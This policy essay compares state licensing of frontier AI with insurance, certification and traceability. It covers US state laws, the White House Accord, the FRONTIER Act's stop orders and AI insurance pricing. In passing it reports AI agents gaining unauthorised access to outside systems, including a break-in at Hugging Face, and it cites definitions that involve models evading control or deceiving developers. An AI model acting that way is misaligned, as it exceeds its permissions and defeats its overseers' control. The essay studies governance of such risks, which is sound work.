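# Insurance, certification and traceability as alternatives to state licensing of frontier AI

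## What governing frontier AI without a state licence would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computation that goes into training instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and California and New York use the same figure. All three states put most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

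These laws address catastrophic risk, which the states define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York counts an evasion only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). All three definitions exclude lawful federal government activity.

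A state could control such a risk by requiring developers to get a licence. Several proposals would instead rely on insurers, private certifiers and good records, and the question is whether these could hold developers to equally strict limits.

### Licences and the weaker alternatives

A company may usually do whatever no law forbids. Where a licence is required, the activity is illegal until a public authority permits it, as with the sale of a new medicine.

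Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Under a licence, the company can't release the model until it persuades an official to approve the release. A disclosure duty is much weaker, because the company must report what the tests found but can then release the model anyway. Liability also leaves the decision with the company, and courts get involved only after people have fallen ill and sued. The prospect of paying damages is meant to deter the company from releasing the model. Under a voluntary promise, the company can follow its own policy or break it, and breaking it does some damage to its reputation.

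Liability does much to keep ordinary products safe, because a company that harms a few customers is still around to pay damages and learn from the mistake. A company that causes a catastrophe may not be around to do either. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy researcher Dean Ball also worries that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to hide risks. A developer that discovers an unlikely but terrible danger that no outsider has noticed can keep quiet, then later argue in court that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable.

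The usual case against licensing is that officials would have to define a safe model before anybody knows what one looks like. John Bailey makes roughly this argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a decent argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against letting officials refuse a licence. They could hold that power without detailed rules, although it would invite arbitrary decisions.

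### Polycentric governance

The idea that several authorities can produce order together has its own literature. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, a 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, described American metropolitan areas as polycentric, meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision-making, such as municipalities, school districts and water boards. Reformers of the time considered this arrangement a mess and wanted to replace it with one big government. The article argued that whether it worked had to be settled by observation, and that it could work well if the centres took account of one another by competing, signing contracts and taking disputes to a central body such as a court.

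The article also distinguished deciding to provide a service from producing it. The city of Lakewood, California, bought its policing from the county instead of running a police force. A government could likewise require inspections of frontier models without employing the inspectors itself.

Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career testing these ideas in the field. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations with others that had failed to. The successful communities shared several features. They monitored each other, or paid monitors who answered to them. They used graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated offences. Where the resource was large, they nested small groups inside bigger ones, which handled whatever the small groups could not.

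All of this evidence comes from settings where people survive a breach. When a farmer takes water out of turn, his neighbours lose part of a crop, the next farmer in line sees it happen, and the offender pays a small fine. Graduated sanctions are the hardest condition to apply to irreversible harm, because a heavier penalty for a second offence comes too late if the first is an engineered epidemic.

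A partial solution is to punish earlier and smaller failures, such as a skipped test or a late report, for which small first penalties make sense. But this depends entirely on monitoring, and a training run is much harder to monitor than an irrigation gate because rivals cannot see it from nearby and the developer has commercial reasons to keep them from looking.

Irreversible harm is less of a problem for nested levels of governance. If anything, it is a reason to want more levels, since a higher body might catch what a lower one missed. But the higher body must be able to act in time and have the power to stop the activity.

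Polycentric systems are attractive partly because different places try different rules and everyone learns from the failures. Ball presents experimentation as the main advantage of his own proposal, arguing that nobody yet knows what good AI governance looks like. Experimentation works as long as the failures are small enough to learn from.

### Insurance, certification and traceability

An insurer takes on a developer's potential losses in return for a premium, and it can attach conditions. A home insurer, for example, asks about the locks and the wiring, and it charges more or refuses cover if the answers are unsatisfactory.

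A certifier checks a model or a company against a written standard and issues a statement that other people can rely on. Electrical goods have been certified this way for more than a century. Underwriters Laboratories, a private American organisation now called UL, tests appliances for the risk of fire and shock, and many shops prefer to stock the ones that carry its mark.

Traceability is the ability to follow records from a harm or a model back to the hardware, training run and people behind it. The batch code on a bag of spinach does this for food. When customers fall ill, the grocer can use the code to find out where the leaves came from and remove that batch from the shelves, but the code doesn't make the spinach safer unless someone acts on it.

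Insurance, certification and traceability can each be purely private arrangements. A developer that dislikes the terms can then refuse them and face only the consequences its customers, lenders and suppliers choose to impose. The state can also make participation compulsory. Most American drivers must carry insurance, though private companies sell it, and from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

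The state can also license the private body instead of the developer. In Ball's scheme, a state legislature authorises its attorney general or a commission to license private standard-setting bodies. A developer may opt in, and the private body then audits it about once a year. In return, the developer is protected from all tort liability in that state (liability to injured people who sue for damages), unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the private body tolerates violations, the state can revoke its licence, and every developer it covers immediately loses the protection.

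Ball presents the opt-in as a virtue because a developer can leave whenever it likes and, at worst, return to ordinary liability. But a developer with little fear of lawsuits also has little reason to join. A private body writes the standards, but only the state can grant the immunity from lawsuits that attracts developers. California has moved some way in this direction. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions new California laws from autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

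### What binds developers in December 2026

No American law described here requires a frontier developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Most federal measures are voluntary. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that set up a framework under which companies can give the government access to a model for thirty days before release. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act.

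The most prominent federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

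The Accord describes four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine lists:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
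4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its central sentence says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that vets foreign investment in the United States, says a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could ever show that a company had breached a commitment worded that way. In the slightly firmer closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies say they are "committed to doing this". But critics in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*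 point out that the document does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or set out any consequences for a breach.

On 3 December the White House set some deadlines, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot but add no penalty for breaking it. The companies' pledge to meet regularly and set standards together also creates a legal risk, since competitors who coordinate can face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

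The state laws are binding. California's came first, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly called its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch". According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but companies still write them. The law lists the topics that the framework must address but sets no limit on acceptable risk. Developers must also publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, so the public may not learn of the risks until the day of release.

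In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design as a way to gather evidence, since companies disclose the practices they choose and government bodies check the claims. They also want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, but the statute's definition might be too narrow for that. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Such an event need not count if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic.

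New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with a new state office by that date. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. In Illinois, filing and whistleblower duties also start on 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits are not required until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will operate their models in all of them.

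One Illinois provision requires large frontier developers to register but does not license them. From 2027, none may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact people, and the provision gives the agency no power to turn a developer down because its model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Even the $1 million maximum for a first violation of the main duties is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

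These laws could still change. A December 2025 executive order seeks a uniform national AI policy in place of differing state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) treats the order as a threat to SB 53.

| Arrangement | Status on 5 December 2026 | Usual deadline for incident reports | Mandatory outside audit | Largest main penalty |
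|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 | None | No, only a promise | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
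| EU AI Act, largest models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company behind such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

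Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a company does not need the Commission's approval before it puts a model on the market.

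## The powers of a licensing regulator

The argument for going further than these laws and making developers wait for permission starts with the people a model could harm. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have used it, and they will have had no chance to refuse the risk or charge for bearing it. The developer collects the revenue but bears only a small part of the possible loss, so even an honest company that weighs its own gains and losses will accept more danger than the people exposed to it would.

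Many industries that put outsiders at risk need no licence, because courts can make them repair the damage. A court can order a factory to clean up a river, but it cannot recall an engineered virus, or an AI model whose weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model) have already reached thousands of computers.

Compensation afterwards cannot make up for the harm. It cannot reach people who were killed, and the developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could order. A developer with assets of $100 billion loses the same $100 billion whether its model does $200 billion of damage or $5 trillion, so liability beyond its assets does not deter it.

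If lawsuits can neither repair the harm nor properly deter it, somebody has to prevent it. The developer is poorly placed to decide alone whether to release the system, since it profits from the release. On this argument, a public authority should decide first.

The case for licensing also depends on somebody being able to detect the danger in advance, a premise its supporters state less often. If tests reveal nothing, a licence does little more than delay the harm by the length of the review. Detection may also be getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

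The premises also show only that a public authority should be able to stop a dangerous model, not that every model should wait for approval. An authority that watched developers closely and could issue a stop order within hours would do just as well. But if the authority is slow or focused on the wrong things, a model that needs a licence stays unreleased, while one subject only to stop orders is released. A licence is therefore most valuable against harms that arrive quickly and give little warning.

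The best-known early statement of the case is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI companies. It describes three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and capabilities spread quickly once a model is stolen, copied or published. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. Unexpected capabilities are a reason to doubt a developer who calls its model safe, but they are also a problem for licensing, because an official could miss them too.

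### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the federal government later turned against regulating frontier AI. The idea came back in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In Lawfare, Charlie Bullock describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, some of whom considered requiring approval for AI models, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs. The advocacy group Encode quotes White House adviser Kevin Hassett as wanting AI models released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug."

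The voluntary executive order issued in June expressly ruled out a licensing regime. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, secured that wording because he feared "regulatory capture" by the biggest developers.

Members of Congress have since proposed stronger powers. The closest to a licence comes from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who called on 17 November for mandatory government reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler. Before releasing a covered model, or releasing it again after a substantial change, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another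 30, to look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

However, the developer could also release the model if the government missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in another framework because such a gate is only as binding as the agency's capacity allows. An agency without enough staff would approve models by default. If the deadline were removed, the same agency would instead ban them by default.

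Anthropic (2026) made its own proposal in June, the Advanced AI Framework. It argues that governments should ultimately have some way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offers a menu of ways to do this. In one version, an agency could act if:

1. the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
2. the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
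3. the evaluator had too little time or access;
4. the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards running.

The agency could seek fines, forbid the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. It might have to go to court for each remedy, or it might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second restraint would have a serious drawback, because if the developer and its evaluator followed the procedure but missed a danger, the agency would have to leave the model alone even if the agency's own scientists had found the problem.

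Two other House bills would let officials stop a model without reviewing every release. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Department of Homeland Security. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a power to block unsafe models.

| Proposal | If officials do nothing | Who could stop a model | What would justify stopping it |
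|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The developer may release it after the review period | The NSA, through its recommendations | Recommendations that the developer has not carried out |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer may release it at once | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer may release it at once | The Department of Homeland Security | The department's judgement that it is too dangerous |
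| Anthropic's framework | The developer may release it at once | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A missing or inadequate assessment, or one that finds significant risk |

Some dangers also arise before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so a licence that applied only to release would have missed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover such a case either, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after the disclosure. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing.

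### Six powers

An institution's coercive reach is its power to make a developer comply when the developer would rather not. It has six parts:

1. The institution can bind developers who do not consent. A developer can't escape a statute by declining to sign it, as it could with a contract.
2. It can compel information, including test results that the developer would prefer to keep to itself.
3. It can stop an activity before anyone is harmed. A fine after the event does not count.
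4. It can impose a sanction larger than the gain from disobeying. A smaller one is just a price.
5. It can prevent escape to a laxer authority, such as another state, a more relaxed certifier or a cheaper insurer.
6. It can act across borders, against foreign developers and against domestic ones that move their work abroad.

An insurer, certifier or registry that hoped to replace a licensing agency would need these powers too, or a good substitute for each.

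The powers depend on one another. A regulator can't stop a training run it doesn't know about, and it will learn of fewer runs if developers risk little by hiding them. Governments don't fully hold all six powers either. A national government can bind developers without their consent, but its power is weak across borders. An American state government also faces the risk that developers will leave the state, though those that leave California or New York give up a large market.

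### How a stop order would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains the most detailed stopping power in the current American proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, and it is still in committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The details below come from the July text.

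The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on roughly the scale that the state laws use. Read literally, this would let the Secretary act on a present risk even if the disaster itself were not close, though a court might well read "imminent" more strictly.

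The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before it is issued, the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

A developer that wants to contest the provisional order has ten days to apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order, which requires a full written finding with its factual basis. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the restriction ends, and a new provisional order against the same conduct requires materially different facts. A short administrative delay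 could therefore lift the restriction on a model that the government still considers dangerous.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. It covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the order by training a near-copy under a new name.

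A developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until there is a final order. After that, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which leaves most technical judgements to the Secretary.

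This still falls short of a licence, because a developer can go ahead unless the Secretary notices the danger and acts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment, but objects that it leaves developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model.

### What makes a developer obey

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, failing to report an incident could cost it up to $1 million per violation per day, or 0.7% of its daily revenue. Defying an emergency order could cost it $10 million a day, or 7.3%. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, or almost 15%.

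These fines are too small to outweigh the gain from a successful model. If the forbidden model brought in 10% of the company's revenue, the company could pay the $10 million fine every day and still keep almost $4 million a day. Revenue overstates the gain because running a model is expensive, but it also leaves out the value of staying ahead of rivals, which may matter most to the company.

A flat fine also deters a company less as it grows. The bill's top tier begins at revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, and a fine of $10 million a day would ruin a company of that size. Anthropic proposes penalties that scale with global revenue instead, as the European Union's already do. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover, equal to 150 days of the bill's daily fine.

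An emergency order therefore gets most of its force from criminal penalties and court injunctions. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison. A company can pay a chief executive's fine, but the executive must serve any prison sentence personally. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, which the judge must grant if the government shows that someone has violated the order or is about to. Violating the injunction is contempt of court, which carries separate penalties.

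The order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer break it. This could include a cloud company that keeps the model running. A private body would have to persuade such a company to refuse. A developer that rents its computers would find it hard to defy the order for long, whatever the size of the fine.

I think open defiance is less likely than concealment, because a developer can more easily avoid an order by making sure the Secretary never learns enough to issue one. The bill partly addresses this, since licensed private verifiers would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the prison term applies only to breaking an order. The duties to report incidents and obtain assessments carry the $1 million fine, the bill's weakest penalty, even though its strongest power, the order, depends on the information they provide. General federal law punishes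 lying to an agency, but a company can hide a good deal by staying silent.

### The case against a licence

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. A licensing agency would have to hire some of them away, train its own experts or borrow the developers' staff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers to assess, so the government might manage the work itself. Gottheimer prefers government reviewers because he thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

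A licensing agency that lacks staff can end up relying on the company's employees, as American aviation shows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can enter service in the United States. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates many checks to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the manufacturer pays them. The House transportation committee, which investigated the Boeing 737 MAX, counted about 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement and about 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw them.

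The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. The committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. After the 2012 session, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, and important FAA officials did not understand the change. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

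The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, European regulators did so the next day, and the FAA the day after that.

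The FAA had all the legal powers it needed to regulate the Boeing 737 MAX. It failed because it had delegated safety assessment to Boeing and was then reluctant to ground the plane. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, after 346 people had died in two crashes. This is a serious warning for AI, where the gap in expertise between regulators and companies is probably wider. It is weaker evidence against licensing itself, since the part of the system that failed was the closest to self-certification. US airlines also flew for almost sixteen years from February 2009 without a major passenger crash. However, aviation became that safe partly by studying its accidents, which is a poor way to learn about catastrophic risks.

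A simpler objection is that review is slow. Sixty days is a long time in an industry where rivals release new models every few months, and delay also postpones the model's benefits. Some people in the industry would count the delay as a benefit. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI development should slow down so that safety work could catch up. But a review that takes 60 days because the agency is short of staff adds little safety.

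Sacks worries that large developers would capture the regulator and use licensing to keep out small ones. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can afford a compliance department and a long wait, while a laboratory of twelve engineers can't, and that a stop order could put the small firm out of business before any court ruled on the order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's proposal was likely to draw accusations that the company wants strict rules to protect its own position.

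Exempting small companies answers part of this. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest routine duties for developers that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, as Amuse on X acknowledges. But the emergency orders apply to any developer whose model passes the computing threshold, whatever it has spent. They should, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

I worry more about political misuse. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, which Anthropic publicly disputed. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government was now able and willing to stop a model from spreading, but had no clear answer on who should decide to do so or on what evidence. The FRONTIER Act would address this by making the emergency order the only means by which any federal official,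 including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to cite another reason, such as espionage.

The same clause is a drawback when the Secretary of Commerce prefers not to act, because no other federal official could then step in on those grounds. The department's record on licences to export advanced AI chips to China gives reason for concern. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments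 of that model to China.

Chip exports also show how quickly a national licence becomes hard to enforce abroad. Until Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November, Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The FRONTIER Act would bind a developer's affiliates and successors, so an American company could not avoid an order by transferring the model to a foreign subsidiary. The same order would have little effect on a Chinese laboratory with no American staff or assets. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) from federal government devices, but everyone else in the United States could still download them.

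## How insurers could set conditions on an AI developer

An insurer's influence over a developer depends on how much the developer wants cover, because the insurer can't order it to do anything. A start-up that needs insurance to win customers may accept almost any terms. Frontier developers want cover too, but the largest policies on sale would pay only a small part of what they could owe, and some of these developers have enough cash to do without insurance.

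### How a developer buys cover

Suppose a frontier developer wants $500 million of liability insurance, which would pay the damages if its models injured people or destroyed property. It hires a broker, such as Marsh or Aon, to negotiate with insurers. The broker puts together a file on the company's finances, its models and their users, its safety tests, past incidents and pending lawsuits.

The broker then looks for a lead underwriter, an insurer whose specialists study the file, ask for more information and propose terms. At Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, the lead would be a syndicate, a group of capital providers that underwrites insurance together. The lead negotiates the wording, price and conditions, and takes perhaps 20% of the risk. The broker offers the same terms to other syndicates until the whole risk is covered. These followers mostly rely on the lead's judgement,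 and each is liable only for its own share. The lead can therefore impose one set of conditions on behalf of a dozen insurers, but they can all be misled if it assesses the risk carelessly.

Insurers rarely sell $500 million of cover in a single policy, so the broker stacks several layers. The developer might pay the first $10 million of any loss itself. A primary layer would pay the next $50 million, a middle layer the next $150 million and a top layer the last $300 million. If a court awarded $310 million, the developer would pay $10 million, the primary and middle layers would pay out in full, and the top layer would pay $100 million. The top layer costs less per dollar of cover because fewer losses reach it. Its insurers usually adopt the wording of the primary policy, but they can add exclusions. If they excluded cyberattacks, the developer might have only $200 million of cover against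 them.

These insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. One reinsurer may back many insurers, and if it refuses to share their AI losses, they must carry the whole risk or stop selling the cover. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want reinsurers to use this position to demand minimum checks from the insurers they back. Several of the report's contributors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Others work for insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

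Most policies last a year, so the developer has to renegotiate every year. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which means an eightfold increase between renewals.

| Stage | What the insurer can do | What the developer can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Demand test results, incident records and access for outside testers | Apply to an insurer that asks for less |
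| Quotation | Charge more for weak safeguards | Pay the extra or buy less cover |
| Drafting | Exclude a kind of loss, or cover only named models | Bear that loss itself |
| During the year | Require regular tests and notice of major changes | Bargain these duties away before signing |
| Claim | Refuse to pay if the developer lied or broke a condition | Sue the insurer |
| Renewal | Refuse to continue | Find another insurer or go without |

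Of the conditions an insurer could set, covering only named models is the closest to a licence. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes AI policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A developer with such a policy would need the insurer's agreement to cover each new model, but could still release a model uninsured.

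An insurer's power to refuse a claim gives executives conflicting incentives. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, in the Hindustan Times, reports David Sacks's suggestion that insurance could help enforce the White House Accord. If staff report a safety problem internally, as the Accord envisages, an insurer might in some circumstances use that report to deny directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives who are sued personally. Executives who could lose their own money over an ignored warning have a strong reason to act on it, but also a reason to prefer that staff don't put it in writing.

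### Pricing a risk without a history

A car insurer can look at millions of past crashes. Nobody has comparable records for frontier AI, and old records would go out of date quickly anyway. Trout and colleagues propose a system with eight components to make up for this:

1. **Incident data.** Insurers pool their records of failures and near misses.
2. **Catastrophe models.** They estimate losses that could hit many policyholders at once.
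3. **Standards.** They support written minimum safeguards that an auditor can check.
4. **Contract design.** They define which AI losses a policy covers.
5. **Risk selection.** They audit and test applicants, and turn some away.
6. **Pricing.** They turn the results into a premium.
7. **Monitoring.** They keep testing the system after the policy starts.
8. **Incident response and claims.** They help contain the damage, find out what went wrong, and pay or refuse the claim.

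The components depend on one another. For example, an insurer might exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. To enforce that exclusion, it must show that the fault lay in the model and not in the software the customer built around it. Investigators might have to run the same prompts on the bare model, which they can do only if the customer has kept proper logs.

The report gives a rough formula for the premium:

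Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × correlation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A hypothetical bank's AI agent handles ten million requests a year. If tests suggest that one request in 100,000 leads to a harmful error, the insurer expects 100 such errors a year. At an average of $20,000 each, they would cost $2 million. The insurer takes off 20% because the system has good safeguards, then adds 50% because banking is a risky sector, then 25% for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. This brings the figure to $3 million. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $3.3 million.

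Insurers can estimate the severity of a loss partly from similar losses that people cause, because a chatbot that copies a protected text creates much the same legal problem as an employee who does so. They can also use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave to see how bad the result can get. To estimate the probability, insurers can use evaluations that imitate ordinary use and count the failures.

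Exposure should ideally measure how much customers use the system. Insurers often use revenue as a substitute, but last year's revenue can be badly out of date. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300% from a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

An underwriter would also ask whether the system deals with the public, whether it acts or only recommends actions, and how closely people supervise it. A well-protected system should cost less to insure. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear premiums that differ by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurance discounts of up to 25% for good security.

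This method suits frequent errors that cost fairly little, like the bank's, but works much less well for catastrophes. If testers try 10,000 times to get instructions for a weapon out of a model and fail every time, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A million attempts at that rate would still produce about 300 successes, and real attackers may use methods that the testers never considered.

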